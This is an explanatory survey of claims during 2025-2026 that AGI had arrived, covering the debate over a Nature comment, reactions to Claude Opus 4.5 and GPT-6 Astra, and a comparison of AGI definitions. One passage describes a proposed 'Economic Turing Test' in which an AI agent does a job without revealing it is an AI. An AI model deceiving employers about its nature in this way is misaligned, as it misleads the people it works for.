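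Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature* in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his colleagues weaken it to mean success on benchmarks, which developers can train for. As an example of a test that machines can game, they mention Eugene Goostman's Turing test result, which was much weaker than GPT-4.5's.

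Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. This difference also weakens the reply that humans make things up too. As a commenter at Daily Nous observed, a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her answers may be wrong. The experiment dates from 2025, so someone would have to repeat it with newer models to find out whether they do the same.

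The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes 2023 studies of workplace automation and an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The studies are too old to describe the models of 2026, and the estimate depends on how firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. He argues that text prediction, which engineers optimised the models to do, gives us an alternative explanation for their intelligent behaviour, and that we have no such explanation for humans. He would accept a claim of AGI only if text prediction could not fully account for the system's behaviour.

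This demand is too strong. Every program's behaviour can be fully explained by its mechanism, so no program could meet it, although Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. A system can also have an ability that its mechanism fully explains. For example, a pocket calculator can add even though an engineer can explain every step inside it.

An article in Tech Policy Press blames functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. It argues that the AI industry now uses language to manufacture the signs of thought that philosophers once looked for, which is another form of the gaming problem. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because a reader who grants that language models are intelligent in a fairly general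 way may then appear to have agreed that companies have reached the goal they call AGI.

### Claude Opus 4.5

The comment followed similar claims online. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that in the last days of 2025, some technology commentators on X came to agree that AGI had arrived. Anthropic had updated Claude Code, its programming tool, so that it finished complex tasks far more reliably and with much less supervision. The commentators saw this as a sign that the same system could soon do almost any work people do on a computer. Around the same time, Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

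Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, emphasised the word "general", arguing that language models turned out to be useful for many purposes, whereas developers had trained AlphaGo and other landmark systems for one each. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also suggested that a kind of AGI might already exist, because Claude could program about as well as the company's best engineers. Skill at programming is not enough to support Sloan's claim, which needs only evidence of breadth, or Ball's, which needs evidence about most kinds of paid work.

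Ajeya Cotra countered Ball with the example of a vending machine that Opus 4.5 couldn't run profitably, but she agreed in Planned Obsolescence that people had built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent". Todd checked the systems of early 2026 against four prominent definitions, including OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's "Competent" level, and concluded that they met none. He thought they were worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with a customer who was trying to cheat them, and judging how sure they were of a statement, and they couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game.

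Some people replied that the models were already intelligent enough and only lacked the right harness. Todd answered that some of the gaps seemed to be in the models' own abilities. He added that if nobody has built the necessary harness, nobody has built an AGI yet. His list describes the systems of early 2026, so it doesn't show what later systems can't do.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

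On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he added that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. Huang's remarks about AGI on a podcast had already drawn attention in March, when Fortune (2026) pointed out that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it.

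Gary Marcus responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, but the missing definition is a bigger problem because nobody can check the claim without one.

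Information Age asked two Australian researchers about Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure, like Cotra's vending machine, would refute only a claim about every ability. Rebecca Johnson judged the announcement by OpenAI's own definitions, including the one in its charter, and found "serious flaws".

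In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), the AGI Society confirmed that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". Researchers have no generally accepted test either, so the society compared Astra's published results with many proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

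The report also separates Astra from OpenAI's other models. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. Independent experts still had to examine the proof. Even if it is correct, it is not evidence that Astra can make such discoveries.

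Forrester, a research and consulting company, concluded that Astra meets its definition of AGI. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It divided the path into four stages, and now places Astra at the lowest, "competent AGI". But that stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system could reach it without being autonomous or working across domains, both of which Forrester's general definition requires.

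### Claims after Astra

The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release and wrote about the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

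Mollick asked the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. This took planning and initiative, but only sales over the following months could show whether the business worked. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

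On 22 November, Elon Musk said on X that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Musk was replying to a post about a claim made two days earlier by the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, who said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century problem about where a certain function equals zero. A correct proof would be an extraordinary achievement by a person and a machine working together, but it would not show that the machine exceeds people in nearly every field.

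Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example matters for Chollet's definition, which depends on how little practice a learner needs, but not for definitions that cover only work on a computer.

### GPT-6 Astra under five definitions

Astra is a good test case for the definitions because Brockman and Huang both made claims about it and ARC Prize tested it independently. In the table, "none known" means that there is no known published trial of Astra, though one may exist.

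| Definition | Best published evidence | Verdict on Astra | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness (ARC Prize) | Learns new games about as efficiently as people; AGI not shown | Other skills; learning that lasts for weeks |
| **Paid work** | OpenAI's benchmark results, from 41.4% to 72.6% on three tests of agents (AGI Society) | Not shown to outperform people at most work | The share of jobs it can do; long spells in one job |
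| **Ability lists** | None known for a full list; an earlier model, GPT-5, scored 57% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | Most of the listed abilities, with human comparisons |
| **Conversation** | None known; earlier GPT models passed short tests in text | Would probably pass a short test | Long tests with expert judges |
| **Person test** | None known; Forrester gives an opinion on collaboration | None possible yet | Corrections and promises over weeks, beside a human newcomer |

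Astra's case for being AGI is strongest under the definition based on learning. During the games, it wrote its own software libraries, unprompted, to help solve them. But people can usually still play a game days after learning it, while Forrester observes that what Astra learned disappeared at the end of each run.

On tests of paid work, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores measure its results on particular collections of tasks, not the share of jobs it can do. OpenAI also demonstrated the model laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, but Axios cautioned that its reliability at such work in the real world remained to be seen.

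An "Economic Turing Test" would give more direct evidence. Fletcher and Khan attribute the idea to Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann's threshold for transformative AI is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. The weighting makes "half" more definite than the charter's "most", but the test relies on deception, as the imitation game does.

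For ability lists, the missing evidence could change the verdict either way. Astra is probably stronger than GPT-5 in several domains, but adding up guesses would not produce a valid score. The AGI Society's other benchmarks don't supply the missing evidence, because a system could do very well in research mathematics and still be unable to judge whether two rhythms are the same.

The society's entry for the imitation game relies on earlier GPT models. Astra would likely do well too, since it can presumably write at least as fluently. But like GPT-4.5, it would probably need a suitable persona.

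Two pieces of evidence bear on the person test, though neither applies it directly. OpenAI writes that Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions from context, and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Those habits are useful in someone we delegate work to, but OpenAI is describing its own product. Forrester thinks that today's models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared knowledge as a colleague does. It wrote this the month Astra came out, when nobody outside OpenAI could have worked with the model for that long. We would learn more from a few organisers with good logs than from either statement.

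### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose Ana and Ben both know Astra well. They expect it to learn a theatre's ticketing system in an afternoon and answer questions better than a human newcomer. They also expect it to forget a third of the organiser's corrections unless someone puts them in its notes, and they agree that it couldn't yet do most jobs. Ana calls it an AGI because its abilities are broad and deep, as Chen and his colleagues require. Ben uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, so he says it isn't one.

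Ana and Ben disagree about what "AGI" means. If they replaced the word with their definitions, Ana would say that Astra has broad and deep abilities, Ben would say that it doesn't outperform people at most paid work, and each would agree with the other. A month at the theatre couldn't settle their disagreement, because they both expect it to go the same way.

Carla also uses the charter's definition, but she calls Astra an AGI because she thinks it could already do most jobs better than people. Her disagreement with Ben is factual, and trials in a wide range of jobs could show who is right. She disagrees with Ana about the same fact, although both call Astra an AGI, so comparing labels can hide a disagreement as well as exaggerate one.

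Companies' wording makes this confusion more likely. Fletcher and Khan quote the phrase "most cognitive tasks" from Google's definition and "all tasks" from Microsoft's description of a common view.

Many of the disputes mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about words. Whether Opus 4.5 could run a profitable vending machine was a factual question, but people also had to agree on how many such failures "most" allows. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old is factual, and someone could try to win it now. Marcus and Huang can't tell which kind of disagreement they have until Huang says what he means by AGI.

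Vannacci's dispute with the *Nature* comment doesn't fit either description neatly. Both sides might agree on everything a model will do and still disagree about whether good behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Experiments can help with part of this, for example by testing whether a model becomes less confident when its evidence gets worse, but they can't settle whether a system must also reach its answers in roughly the way people do.

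*Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, from the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, argues that the label doesn't matter, since an automated remote worker available day and night would have the same effect on the economy and politics under any name. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here and see that life has hardly changed, they may decide that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about much more capable systems. Both can be right, because the label may affect how people prepare for a machine without changing what it can do.
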